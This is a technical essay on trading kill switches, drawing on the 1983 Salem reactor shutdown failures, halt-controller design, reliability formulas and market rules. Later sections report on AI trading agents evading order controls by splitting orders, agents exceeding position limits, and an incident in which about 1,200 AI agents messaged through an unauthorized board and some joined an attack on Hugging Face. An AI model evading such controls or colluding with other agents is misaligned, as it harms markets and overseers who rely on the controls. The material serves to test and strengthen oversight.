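These are among 17 cases, all of which ended as expected. The barrier also held after a restart and against a second process that had started before the cut and was using old information. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records the researchers had deliberately falsified. Each condition was run once or twice, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works but doesn't establish how reliable it would be among several companies.

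Getting the companies to take part is harder. If a provider offers neither a barrier nor a complete record, the verdict can only be "indeterminate". Better software on the owner's side can't change that, because it may be impossible to tell from outside whether the provider has dropped the payment or is about to make it. A provider that stays unreachable can also prevent the certificate from ever being issued. Zhu and Wang sensibly never count a timeout as success, but this means an owner may have to decide what to do next without knowing whether the payment will go through.

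Trading firms already have some of these mechanisms. When a firm that uses three brokers halts a program, revoking the program's credential is the cut. Each broker's block on new orders is a barrier once the broker has also cancelled the resting orders, and the brokers' trade reports serve as receipts. Suppose two brokers confirm within a second, but the connection to the third is down and the program had open orders there to buy 5,000 shares. The firm doesn't yet know its position. Until the third broker answers, the firm should keep enough money to pay for those 5,000 shares and avoid placing the same orders elsewhere.

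## Confirming that the halt took effect and controlling restart

Mistakenly believing that a halt has worked is more dangerous than losing contact with a broker, because a firm that loses contact at least knows that its position is uncertain. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown of a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed twice within four days. The plant's owner restarted the reactor between the two failures because nobody had noticed the first one.

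### The failure that a manual shutdown hid

Electrically powered mechanisms hold the control rods out of Salem's reactor core. Their power passes through two circuit breakers, one after the other, so if either opens, the rods drop into the core and shut the reactor down. Each breaker has an undervoltage attachment that opens it when the protection system cuts the attachment's current. The design is fail-safe in that a broken wire would also open the breaker, but a stuck latch in the attachment can still keep the breaker closed.

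On February 22, Unit 1 was starting up at 20 percent power when an electrical fault made the water level in its steam generators fall rapidly. The protection system correctly signaled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, according to a later risk analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The manual switch worked because it also sent current to a second attachment on each breaker, the shunt trip, which the automatic signal did not use.

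The gap was that short only because the operators happened to finish assessing the plant just as the automatic signal arrived. They had been assessing it for 20 to 30 seconds because of the electrical fault. Salem's owner explained in the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983), a form that plant owners fill in, that its investigation had concentrated on the reasons for the manual shutdown.

On February 25, during another startup, both breakers stuck again. This time the operators acted after 25 seconds, or about 30 according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983). They took roughly half an hour to recognize that the automatic system had failed. The next day, NRC inspectors' questions led the owner to reread the computer printout from February 22, which revealed the earlier failure, according to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983).

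Neither event damaged the reactor. The NRC later estimated a 0.23 percent chance of core damage for each event, assuming that operators succeed in a manual shutdown nine times out of ten.

A check on February 22 would have shown that the Salem reactor had stopped. That is the right thing to check during an emergency, but before a restart someone also has to find out whether the automatic halt worked or a person stopped the system by hand. A trading firm could miss such a failure, as Salem did, if its loss limit failed to cancel any orders and a trader cancelled them by hand three seconds later. The account would look exactly as it should, but the firm would still be relying on the broken limit the next morning.

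An earlier warning came on January 6, when one of the two breakers at the neighboring Unit 2 failed to open, but the other shut the reactor down, and the operator noticed the stuck one, according to the NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1's breakers too. The NRC later listed dirt, wear, and corrosion from improper lubrication that January among the possible causes of the February failures. Both breakers had worked on February 20, so even a success two days earlier did not ensure that the next halt would take effect.

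### A signal sent and a result observed

The operators the NRC interviewed could not say whether a red light on the protection system's panel meant that the system had signaled the breakers to open or that the breakers had opened. They also didn't fully trust their alarms, and they had some reason not to. Tests after the event showed that a signal shorter than a hundredth of a second could set off the shutdown alarm without triggering a shutdown. The alarm also stayed lit after its cause had passed.

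The reactor's power and the position of its control rods were better evidence, because they showed the result of the command. The plant's procedure already required operators to shut down the reactor by hand if the power stayed high or the rods failed to move. After the failures, the NRC required them to act as soon as the panels showed a current demand for a shutdown, without first assessing the rest of the plant. It accepted that this would cause some unnecessary shutdowns.

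In trading, a message that the kill switch has sent its cancellations confirms only that the command was sent. The broker's or clearing firm's list of open orders and positions shows the result. The strategy's own record is a poor substitute, because a fault in the strategy may be the reason for the halt. The program that checks the result should have its own login to the broker and accept only a reading taken after the command, because a copy saved even a second earlier can't show whether the halt worked.

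The check that a halt took effect can also mislead. On a visit in March, NRC staff saw at least ten panel indicators that seemed to have a burned-out bulb. Each indicator normally had two bulbs, so it could still light up with one, but with both burned out it would have looked the same as an indicator that was correctly unlit. An empty list of open orders is similarly ambiguous, because the account may have no open orders or the request for the list may have failed. It is safer to look up each order by its identifier and wait until the broker reports it as cancelled or fully traded.

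### A second way to stop

In July 1983, the NRC sent every plant *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance that should shut a reactor down but doesn't. Before restarting after an unplanned shutdown, owners had to make sure they fully understood what had caused it and how the safety equipment had responded. They also had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip where the breakers had one, and to improve maintenance and testing.

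A broader version of the second connection was controversial. In its report, NUREG-1000, an NRC task force blamed Salem's failure on poor maintenance and management. Yet one of its main remedies for Westinghouse reactors like Salem's was a separate shutdown system of a different design. According to minutes of an NRC advisory committee, W. Kerr asked how this remedy matched the problem.

A second system doesn't clean the first, but it makes neglect of the first less dangerous, and later records offer some support for this. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) reviewed breaker failures from 1986 to early 1991. It found several cases in which one of the two attachments had failed, but only one in which both had failed and the breaker stayed closed. Maintenance had also improved over that period, so the figures can't show how much the second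 attachment contributed. They also don't include how many times the breakers had to open, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

The two attachments still depend on the same breaker. Federal rules in the eCFR now require reactors of Salem's type to have equipment, separate from the shutdown system from sensor to final device, that starts an emergency water supply and stops the turbine. This equipment limits the harm if the rods stay out, though it doesn't insert them. In the worst case the NRC examined for Salem, stopping the turbine within about a minute and a half kept the pressure within design limits even with the reactor still running. A trading firm that can't close a position might similarly limit its loss with an offsetting trade through another broker.

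### A halt controller

A halt controller is a program that carries out the steps of a halt and checks each one before starting the next. It should run separately from the strategy, with its own credentials. The version below is for an account that owns shares. The deadlines are examples, and "cushion" means the fraction of the position's value that is the owner's money.

```
RUNNING       deadline: new broker data every 10 seconds
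    if a trigger fires or the data is late: go to BLOCKING

BLOCKING      deadline: 1 second
    tell the gateway to refuse orders that enlarge the position
    when the gateway confirms the block: go to CANCELLING

CANCELLING    deadline: 5 seconds
    cancel all resting orders that enlarge the position,
        including any that reached the broker just before the block
    when the broker reports each one cancelled or fully traded:
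        if cushion <= threshold and the price is current: go to CLOSING
        otherwise: go to HOLDING

CLOSING       deadline: 60 seconds
    change any stop-loss into an immediate sale
    missing = broker's position - shares in unfinished sale orders
    if missing > 0: sell that many, reduce-only, with a new identifier
    when the position is 0 and no orders are open: go to CONFIRMED

HOLDING       deadline: 5 seconds
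    when the position matches the broker's trade reports
        and any planned stop-loss is in place: go to CONFIRMED

CONFIRMED     deadline: 60 seconds
    read orders and positions again from a second source
    when the two sources agree: go to LATCHED

LATCHED       deadline: 15 minutes for a named person to take charge
    stay here until an authorized person resets the controller

If a deadline passes in any state after RUNNING:
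    keep the block in place, then
    retry -> second route -> withdraw credentials -> call a person
```

No state leads back to RUNNING without a reset, so the program can't resume trading halfway through a halt, even if the price recovers. The controller saves its state to disk at every change. If it crashes while cancelling, it restarts at that step instead of resuming normal operation.

Each deadline has to be longer than the step normally takes, and the deadlines together have to fit into the time before the firm's loss exceeds what it can bear. If the firm holds 10,000 shares, can bear a further loss of $10,000, and the price could fall by 20 cents a minute, it has five minutes. Blocking, cancelling and closing take up to 66 seconds in the example, or 132 seconds if each step needs a full retry. Even with the retries, just under three minutes remain for everything else.

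### When confirmation doesn't arrive

Salem's revised procedure is a good model for escalation. If the first manual switch fails, the operators try a second one and then the buttons for the individual breakers. Next they stop the turbine, cut the supply to the rod mechanisms, and start emergency water injection. If the reactor is still running, they send someone to shut it down from outside the control room. The later steps rely less on the parts that have already failed. NRC staff walked through the control-room steps and found that an operator could complete them in less than half a minute.

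Remembering the steps was harder. The NRC looked at five trainees' written tests, and only one trainee had listed all seven steps correctly. During the first February failure, an operator pulled the handle off the manual switch and had to put it back before he could use the switch. A trading firm can have a program carry out the early steps and leave the ones that need judgment to people.

The controller retries the command in case the first message was lost. This is harmless for a cancellation but can be dangerous for a sale.

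If the retry fails, the controller tries a second route that doesn't share the part that may have broken. The exchange's own kill switch is a better choice than a second login through the same failed network connection, and a clearing firm may be able to reach it when the trading firm can't. Nasdaq lets a trading firm authorize its clearing firm to change the trading firm's risk limits. Lowering a limit below the day's current total triggers the switch, so the clearing firm could then stop the trading firm's orders on that exchange. The trading firm has to request this access itself, so it must do so in advance.

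The controller revokes the strategy's credentials in case the strategy is still sending orders by a path that the block missed. The controller keeps its own credentials because it needs them to cancel orders and sell.

**Calling a named person** is the last resort, but the controller should place the call as soon as the first retry fails, because the person may need minutes to answer and understand the problem. The controller should require an acknowledgment and call a deputy if none comes. At Citigroup, an e-mail to the covering desk went unanswered for four hours. The person also needs to know the last confirmed position, the orders whose status is unknown, and what the controller has already tried.

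### How a repeated sale overshoots

If no confirmation of an order arrives by the deadline, the order may still have been executed. A controller that treats the missed deadline as a failure and resends the order may sell the same shares twice.

Suppose a simple controller tries to close a position of 10,000 shares at $97. It sends an order to sell 10,000 every two seconds until the broker's reports show a position of zero. The broker executes each order at once, but its reports arrive seven seconds late. By the time the first report arrives, the controller has sent four orders and sold 40,000 shares, so the account is short 30,000. If the price returns to $100, the short position loses $90,000, three times the loss that set off the halt. Knight's Power Peg went wrong in a similar way, because it kept sending orders after another system had recorded that they were complete.

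Order identifiers prevent the simplest version of this mistake. As with Khan's gate, every retry has to keep the original identifier so that the broker can reject duplicates. The firm should test that its broker does this. Identifiers don't help if the controller miscounts and sends a second sale order under a new identifier.

A reduce-only order covers that case. It can shrink a position but can't open one on the other side, so the broker or exchange reduces or rejects any order that exceeds the shares still held. In the example, the first order would sell the 10,000 shares and the other three would do nothing. Such orders are common on cryptocurrency exchanges, but many stockbrokers don't offer them. Without them, the firm's gateway can apply the same rule, but it has to account for unfilled sell orders as well as the current position. Neither version protects a firm that sends one sale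 to each of two brokers, unless something tracks the total across both.

### A partial fill and a lost connection

The account from the earlier example holds 10,000 shares, with a resting order to buy 2,000 at $96 and a stop-loss order to sell 10,000 at $95. The price falls to $97 and triggers the halt. The owner has borrowed heavily, so the controller has to close the position.

| Time | Event | Shares held | Shares in open sale orders | Controller's next step |
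|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The loss limit triggers | 10,000 | 10,000 (stop-loss) | Block new purchases, cancel the resting one |
| 2 seconds | The price touches $96, and 500 shares of the purchase trade | 10,500 | 10,000 (stop-loss) | Wait for the cancellation |
| 3 seconds | The broker cancels the other 1,500 | 10,500 | 10,000 (stop-loss) | Change the stop-loss into an immediate sale, sell 500 more |
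| 5 seconds | 6,000 shares have sold | 4,500 | 4,500 | Nothing, because no shares are missing |
| 6 seconds | The connection to the broker fails | Unknown | Unknown | Reconnect and try the second route |

If the controller had used the position at the start of the halt, it would have sold 10,000 shares and left 500 unsold. Using only the 4,500 shares still held at five seconds would have made it sell those shares twice. Subtracting unfinished sales from the current position avoids both errors.

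After the connection fails, the account could hold anything from zero to 4,500 shares. The open sales may have finished, or they may still be waiting for buyers. The broker may have cancelled them, since some brokers and exchanges cancel a client's orders when the connection drops. The controller can't tell whether another sale would close the position or sell more shares than the account holds.

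If the controller does nothing and the sales were cancelled, the owner loses $4,500 for each dollar the price falls. If it sells 4,500 shares short through another broker and the original sales then finish, the owner loses the same amount for each dollar the price rises. Waiting is usually better for the first minute or so, while the controller asks the clearing firm or a person telephones the broker. If the price is falling quickly and nobody answers, the short sale may be worth the risk, but a person should make that choice. When the connection returns, the controller must read the trades it missed before it sends anything.

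### Reset without restarting

The latch matters because a loss can shrink or a price feed recover before anyone has found out what went wrong. At Salem, the alarm panel kept a record of the event that had called for a shutdown, while other lights went out once the plant's readings returned to normal. A person deciding on a restart needs to know both what called for the shutdown and whether the readings have returned to normal.

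The emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850, separates the reset from the restart, which protects anyone still reaching into the machine. In trading, the hidden danger is usually an old instruction. Suppose a strategy had a target of 12,000 shares at 10:00, just before a halt closed its position. If someone resets the switch at 10:40 and trading resumes at once, the strategy will immediately buy 12,000 shares to meet a target calculated 40 minutes earlier. A reset should therefore only make trading possible again. The strategy should discard its old orders and targets, load its position from the broker, and wait for a separate command to start.

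The trader who runs the strategy shouldn't be the one to reset it, because they have a reason to want it back quickly. The authority could be divided as it was under Salem's new rules, which let the operations manager approve a restart if the review had clearly found the cause and all the equipment had worked. If either was in doubt, a committee had to investigate, and the plant's general manager decided whether to restart. The NRC also doubted that the shift supervisors could interpret the computer's printout well enough, so the owner agreed to have an instrument specialist read it before every restart.

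A trading firm could let its duty risk manager reset an ordinary halt and require a more senior person if the cause is unknown or any step missed its deadline. This keeps most false halts short, so people have less reason to disable the switch. Before either person resets the controller, someone should check the following:

1. What set off the halt, and has that cause gone or has someone fixed it? If the fix was new software, is the same version on every server?
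2. Did the automatic halt do its work, or did a person get there first? The times of each command and each confirmation should settle this.
3. Do the broker's orders, positions and cash match the strategy's records? Nobody should restart while the fate of an order is unknown.
4. Is the kill switch itself ready again, with its limits in place and the account's earlier peak value still stored?

After the restart, the strategy can trade in small sizes until its first orders and positions also match the broker's records.

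Exchanges may add their own latch. A firm can adjust its Nasdaq kill-switch limit on its own screen before a halt, but once the switch has triggered, someone has to telephone Nasdaq's trade desk to have the limit reset. Requiring a call keeps a faulty program from restoring its own access. But Nasdaq doesn't list any checks that the firm must complete before calling, and the desk can't see whether the firm has repaired its software. The firm should therefore decide in advance who may make the call.

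## Testing a kill switch and measuring its reliability

The checks before a restart can show that a kill switch is ready that morning, but they are a poor guide to whether it will work later, as the failures at Salem illustrate. They also don't measure how much loss the switch would fail to prevent or how much ordinary trading it blocks.

### What to measure

A switch can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a firm needs all six.

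| Measure | How to take it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a confirmed safe state | From the moment the trigger's condition becomes true until a second source confirms the safe state | Starting the clock when the program sends its command |
| Exposure left | The position and open orders at that moment, valued at a bad price | Leaving out orders that can still trade |
| Actions after the halt | Orders and trades that take effect after the trigger | Counting only orders sent after it |
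| Failure on demand | Failed halts divided by the occasions that needed one | Counting a halt as a success when a person rescued it |
| False halts | Halts with nothing to protect against, per hour of operation | Leaving out short halts that nobody complained about |
| Cost to legitimate work | Sound orders refused or delayed, in trades and in money | Counting refusals without asking what they cost |

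An average halt time can hide a dangerously slow halt. If nineteen halts take 2 seconds each and the twentieth takes ten minutes, the average is about 32 seconds. A firm that can bear only five minutes of losses therefore needs to know the longest halt time as well as the average.

### How hidden failures build up

A kill switch is idle nearly all the time, so it can break without anyone noticing until a test or a real emergency. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook used mainly for oil and gas installations, calls this a dangerous undetected failure. The handbook counts shutdowns that start for no reason among "safe" failures, but that label would not suit a trading halt that sells the whole position by mistake.

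IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its version for process plants, rate a rarely used safety function by its average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this number is both the chance that the function can't respond when needed and the share of time it is out of order.

The formula follows from how a hidden failure accumulates. Suppose a switch develops λ hidden failures a year, and someone tests it every τ years and repairs whatever the test finds. Just after a test, the switch works. After a further time t, the probability that it has broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ just before the next test, and its average is half the final value:

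average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × τ / 2

For a switch with 0.02 hidden failures a year, or one in fifty years, the result depends on how often the firm tests it.

| Test interval | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One year | 1% |
| Three months | 0.25% |
| One month | 0.08% |
| One week | 0.02% |

The switch breaks equally often in every row. More frequent tests only shorten the time it stays broken.

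A firm can hardly learn λ from its own tests. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with two hidden failures per million hours, or about 0.018 a year, will pass about 56 yearly tests before one finds a failure. A plant with 25 such components would find a failure about every two years. Process plants therefore pool their records. The handbook by Ottermo and colleagues draws on more than 3 billion operating hours for equipment above the sea surface alone. No comparable public record seems to exist for trading kill switches, so the 0.02 in these examples is an assumption.

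Software doesn't wear out as a valve does. Its hidden failures usually follow a change, such as a new release, an expired password or a check that someone switched off, so a firm should test after every change as well as on a schedule. Even in physical plants, Lundteigen suspects in *Reliability Analysis*, a university course text, that faults of design, installation and use contribute more to unreliability than random breakdowns do. One of her examples is a smoke detector that works but hangs where smoke may never reach it, a fault that pressing its test button would not reveal.

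The formula suits functions needed less than about once a year. A size limit that checks every order is in constant use, so its designers should measure dangerous failures per hour instead.

### Testing the whole chain

A safety function works only if its sensor, logic and final element all work. If the three fail independently and their failure probabilities are small, the chance that the function fails is roughly the sum of the three probabilities. With 0.02 hidden failures a year in each part and monthly tests of all three, that sum is 0.25 percent.

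Testing only a kill switch's logic makes the switch look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a developer feeds a false loss to the halt program every month and checks that it issues a cancellation command, but nobody tests the broker's trade reports that supply the real loss or the route by which the broker receives the cancellation. Over five years without a test, each of those two parts has an average failure probability of about 5 percent. The firm can correctly report an average failure probability of 0.08 percent for the program, while the average for the whole switch is about 10 percent.

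Lundteigen analyzes a plant's shutdown function, which uses three sensors, two of which must agree, a single logic unit, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. If the parts are tested yearly and fail independently, the function fails on 0.07 percent of demands, and the logic unit causes more than half of those failures. She then assumes that 5 percent of the sensors' failures and 10 percent of the valves' failures come from shared causes, such as a bad maintenance procedure. Under that assumption, the function fails on 0.22 percent of demands, triple the earlier figure, and the valves cause two-thirds of the failures while the logic unit causes only a fifth.

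IEC 61508 grades such functions in four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers failure probabilities from 1 to 10 percent, and each higher level is ten times stricter. On that scale, the shared causes move the example from level 3 down to level 2, although Lundteigen's text places both results in level 2. In trading, two cancellation routes that use the same expired password would fail together, as the valves do.

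A test of the right part can still miss faults. A monthly cancellation on a practice account, for example, can't reveal that the program lacks permission to cancel orders on the real one. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of plant control systems, splits the formula in two. Here c is the share of hidden failures that the test can find, and T is the period for which the function stays in service:

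average probability of failure on demand ≈ ½ × c × λ × τ + ½ × (1 − c) × λ × T

With a monthly test that detects 90 percent of failures and five years in service, the first term is 0.075 percent and the second is 0.5 percent. The total is about seven times what the simple formula gives. Testing weekly would reduce the total only from 0.58 to 0.52 percent, because failures the test can't detect keep accumulating. A more complete test would reduce it far more.

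A firm can also use the formula to schedule tests. According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires plants to derive the test frequency from this kind of calculation. If the three parts together develop 0.06 hidden failures a year and the firm accepts a 0.1 percent chance of failure, it should test the whole chain every 12 days.

### What a clean record proves

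A run of tests without a failure can be used to calculate an upper limit on a kill switch's failure rate. If the switch fails with probability p on each test, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. For 120 tests without a failure, the limit is about 2.5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

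| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Time needed at one test a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 120 | 2.5% | 10 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years |

Monthly drills are too infrequent to establish a failure rate of 0.1 percent. Automated tests can run thousands of times, but they usually leave out the people and the broker.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real emergencies. Munirathinam's interceptor stopped all 120 test runs, but every run used the same mock task. Another 3,000 runs on that task would have tightened the bound without showing what happens when the network fails halfway through a halt. Spreading the tests over many kinds of fault is more useful, even though each kind then gets fewer tests.

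If a test fails and the firm repairs the cause, the earlier successes came from the unrepaired switch, so strictly the count starts again. If the firm kept the old count, 119 successes and one failure would leave a failure rate of about 3.9 percent plausible, but that figure would apply only to the switch before the repair.

The same shortcut works for false halts. If the switch runs for a year of trading (250 days of 6.5 hours, or 1,625 hours) without a false halt, its true rate could still be about three false halts a year.

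### What order controls cost simulated agents

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, built a simulated market to test the controls around AI trading agents. Its gates can refuse an order, while its detectors check orders afterwards and raise an alert if they match a suspicious pattern. Neither halts an agent, but the experiments measure disruption to legitimate work much more carefully than most tests of kill switches described so far.

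Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were given legitimate jobs in 1,680 12-minute sessions, making one decision a minute. In half of the sessions, the model had to buy a fixed quantity cheaply, and neither model set off an alert. In the other half, the model acted as a market maker. The strictest gate rejected orders that were too large, added a third price level, would trade against the agent's own resting orders, or would push its total resting quantity over a cap. It could also reject new orders from an agent that cancelled too many. In some sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

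| Sonnet as a market maker | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder, no gate | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| No reminder, strictest gate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Reminder, no gate | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Reminder, strictest gate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The gate removed every alert and about 15 percent of Sonnet's two-sided trading. Of the 89 orders it refused, 63 broke the limit on price levels and only 9 broke the cap on total quantity. A firm that wanted to recover the lost trading could therefore reconsider the price-level limit and keep the quantity cap.

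The reminder is an advisory control, and its effect depended on the model. It reduced Sonnet's alerts with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku had set off only 3 alerts in 240 sessions without a gate. With the reminder, it traded 2.8 fewer lots per session and had no detectable drop in alerts.

The zero alert counts with the gate on are weaker evidence than they seem. Every alert in these sessions came from an agent trading with itself, and the gate rejects any order that would do that, so the count would be zero even if the detector were broken. The cap on total quantity also keeps another detector from being triggered, because the gate stops an agent's resting orders at twice the market's normal depth and the detector reacts only at three times.

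A trading firm can make the same mistake with its loss limit. If a size limit always stops faulty orders first, the firm can't tell whether a loss limit that never trips is working or broken. It has to test the loss limit with the size limit bypassed, in a simulation or with very small positions.

Nandi and colleagues also looked for ways around the controls. A script that split an order for 60 lots into six orders for 10 got past both the per-order gate and the original detectors in all 40 sessions. An automated search in the simulated market then found other schedules that exploited the market's response to large displayed orders without setting off any of the detectors. The calm simulation made these schedules look harder to detect than they were: when the researchers replayed three of those found without a gate on recorded Nasdaq prices, which move more, they caused alerts in 16 to 23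 of 30 periods.

A detector caught all 2,400 sessions that used such schedules, though this is less impressive than it sounds because the detector had trained on the same family of strategies. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. If those sessions also lasted 12 minutes and every alert started a halt, the market maker would average 0.75 false halts an hour, or nearly five in a 6.5-hour trading day.

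Refusing trades doesn't always reduce profit. Under the cap, a slower market maker lost 31 percent of its volume with no detectable change in profit. A firm that judged the cap by volume alone would conclude that the cap did serious harm.

All these results depend on a simplified market with one account and one product. Both models come from the same company, and 7 to 8 percent of their sessions were incomplete because a reply was unreadable.

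### A trading record from the company that runs the agents

Real trading records include failures that a simulation's designer didn't think of. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,627 positions that four AI agents closed between February 12 and August 27, 2026. All of its authors are affiliated with Hygentra AI, which runs the agents, markets agent trading to investors and brokers, and paid for the study. They published the trade data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations but can't check how the company recorded the trades.

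The prices were live for all 2,627 positions, but 2,144 of the positions were paper trades. The other 483 involved real orders on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. The model set a stop-loss (or "stop") for each position, and ordinary software carried out the exit.

Of the agents' gross loss, 97.5 percent fell within the declared stops. Over all losing trades, the agents lost 1,570.5 percentage points, of which 38.7 were outside the stops. For example, a position with a 1 percent stop that lost 1.2 percent would count as 1 point inside and 0.2 outside.

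That figure can't distinguish a harmless pattern from a dangerous one. Suppose 100 positions with 1 percent stops all lose money. If each loses 1.025 percent, about 97.5 percent of the total loss is inside the stops. If 99 lose exactly 1 percent and the last loses 3.5 percent, the share is the same, but the last stop failed badly. The detailed figures are more useful because they show that only 1.5 percent of losing trades lost more than one and a half times the declared amount, and 0.8 percent lost more than twice that amount.

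These percentages also ignore position size, which was missing for about 89 percent of the trades, so a failed stop on a large position counts the same as one on a small position. In paper trading, the simulator sets the price at which a stop closes the position, so a good result there is weak evidence about real exits.

Something other than the agents' own stops and targets closed 323 positions, or 12.3 percent of the total. Some ended when the company shut down a trading run, and others when its software found that the exchange no longer showed the position. The gains and losses on these trades are therefore not evidence that the stops work.

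In the most serious failure, a configuration change during a system migration left the software unable to carry out stops or profit targets from August 13 to 25, while positions remained open. Those 13 days are 6.6 percent of the 197-day record. That percentage is the stops' probability of failure on demand in the second sense, the share of time out of order, from this event alone. It is about 80 times the probability for a switch with 0.02 hidden failures a year and monthly tests. The period also included the sharpest rally in the record. When the software resumed, it recorded overdue stops at their declared prices, so the 97.5 percent figure may be too favorable.

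The limit on open positions failed for longer. Each agent was allowed to hold five positions at once, but one held more for 28 days, reaching seven. The company counts this as one breach in 24 trading runs, which is accurate but makes the breach sound brief. A gateway that counted correctly would have refused the sixth position within moments.

The limit also applied to each run separately. From May 9, every agent had two runs going at once, so it could hold ten positions without breaking the rule. In 31 percent of cases, the second run opened a position in the same asset and direction as one the agent already held in the first.

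Naja and colleagues conclude that the agents stayed disciplined, with exceptions. Their data support this for ordinary losing trades. The exceptions matter more for a kill switch, because it is meant to work on unusual days.

### A full drill

A drill tests the actual shutdown chain, including the broker, the passwords and the people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece from November 2026, proposes a "stand-down drill" for AI agents. The organization tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. The article calls for testing agents as a team. It cites an incident from July in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately, exchanged messages through an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the software platform Hugging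 Face. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards.

For trading, a full drill could use a real account with small positions, since a practice account has different credentials and limits. It would have five steps:

1. Inject the fault as early in the chain as possible. Feed a false price or a set of false trades into the data that the trigger reads. Pressing the stop button skips the sensor, and lowering the loss limit skips the data.
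2. Cut the connection to the broker partway through the halt, for example after it has cancelled two of five orders. Repeat the drill with the cut at a different moment, because a halt that survives a cut before the first cancellation may not survive one during a sale.
3. Halt several programs together. They may all send cancellations at once and exceed the number of messages the broker accepts per second. With AI agents, check whether one that is still running picks up the work of one that has stopped.
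4. Verify the result from outside. Someone with a separate login reads the orders and positions from the broker, then tries to place an order with each halted program's credentials. The broker or gateway should refuse it. Keep watching for as long as the slowest delegated job could take.
5. Restart by the normal procedure, and prove that every test setting is gone. A drill that leaves a limit disabled or a false price in place has created the fault it was looking for.

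Some drills should be held without telling the people on duty the date in advance. Citigroup's failure happened on a public holiday with one team away, so a drill on an ordinary working day with everyone present would have missed part of the problem.

If the drill fails, the programs should stay stopped until someone repairs the switch. Lundteigen and Rausand show why, using the example of a pair of safety devices that a plant tests once a year. Stopping the plant during repairs adds no unprotected time, but running it without protection during a month-long repair adds about 57 times as much unprotected time as the hidden failures themselves cause.

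### Matching the evidence to the question

A firm needs several kinds of evidence about a kill switch's reliability, because drills are too slow to measure rare failures and simulations can't show that a password has expired.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Whether a limit exists, and whether every known route to the market passes through it | A check that someone has switched off, or a broker that ignores the command |
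| Simulation | How the controls behave in thousands of runs, including faults too dangerous to stage, and what they cost | Any fault or market behavior the designer left out |
| Drill | Whether the whole chain worked that day, and how long each step took | Rare failures, and faults nobody thought to inject |
| Live record | Real outages, false halts and late exits | Emergencies that have not happened yet |

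The audit should usually come first, because it takes little effort and can rule a design out. Wang and Saxena found missing limits in trading agents without placing an order. If the code contains a route around the halt, rehearsing the halt is pointless.

A false halt during live trading also tests every step after the trigger, under real conditions and at a time the staff didn't choose. The firm has already lost trades to the halt, so before anyone resets the switch, it should record the same times, exposures and late actions as it would in a drill.

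## What laws and market rules require

Laws and market rules can require an alert, the ability to stop a system, or the protective action itself. They differ in whether they also require proof that the measure works. Trading rules include all three kinds of requirement. AI laws mostly require the ability to stop a system, and many are not yet in force.

### American brokers must reject orders over a limit

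Knight Capital paid its $12 million penalty under the SEC's market access rule. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers any broker or dealer that can send orders to an exchange or lets a customer do so. The firm's controls must reject an order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size.

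Rejecting an order is a protective action that takes effect without anyone's consent. The credit and capital limits apply to the combined total of orders, so a program can't get around them by sending many small ones. The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial controls. A hedge fund therefore can't run the limits itself and ask its broker to rely on them.

The rule applies to incoming orders. It doesn't require the broker to cancel resting orders or close positions, so a broker could comply and still have no quick way to withdraw orders it accepted before a fault appeared. It also lets the broker choose the limits, provided they are "appropriate".

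The broker must prove compliance through documents. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Neither step requires anyone to test whether the system refuses a bad order. Knight's review the year before its failure missed the gap in its controls.

The CFTC regulates futures. Its proposed Regulation AT would have required trading firms to have their own order-cancellation systems, but the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020. The *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* it adopted that year apply to exchanges, which must put all electronic orders through pre-trade controls, and don't require trading firms to have their own kill switches.

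### The European kill switch covers orders but not positions

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) defines kill functionality for the EU. It has applied since January 3, 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Several of the regulation's other duties are stricter than the kill functionality requirement.

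| What the trading firm must do | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|
| Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Ability to stop |
| Block orders with an extreme price, value or size, and limit the number of messages | Executed action |
| Block or cancel orders that could take the firm past its own risk limits | Executed action |
| Disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | Executed action with a latch |
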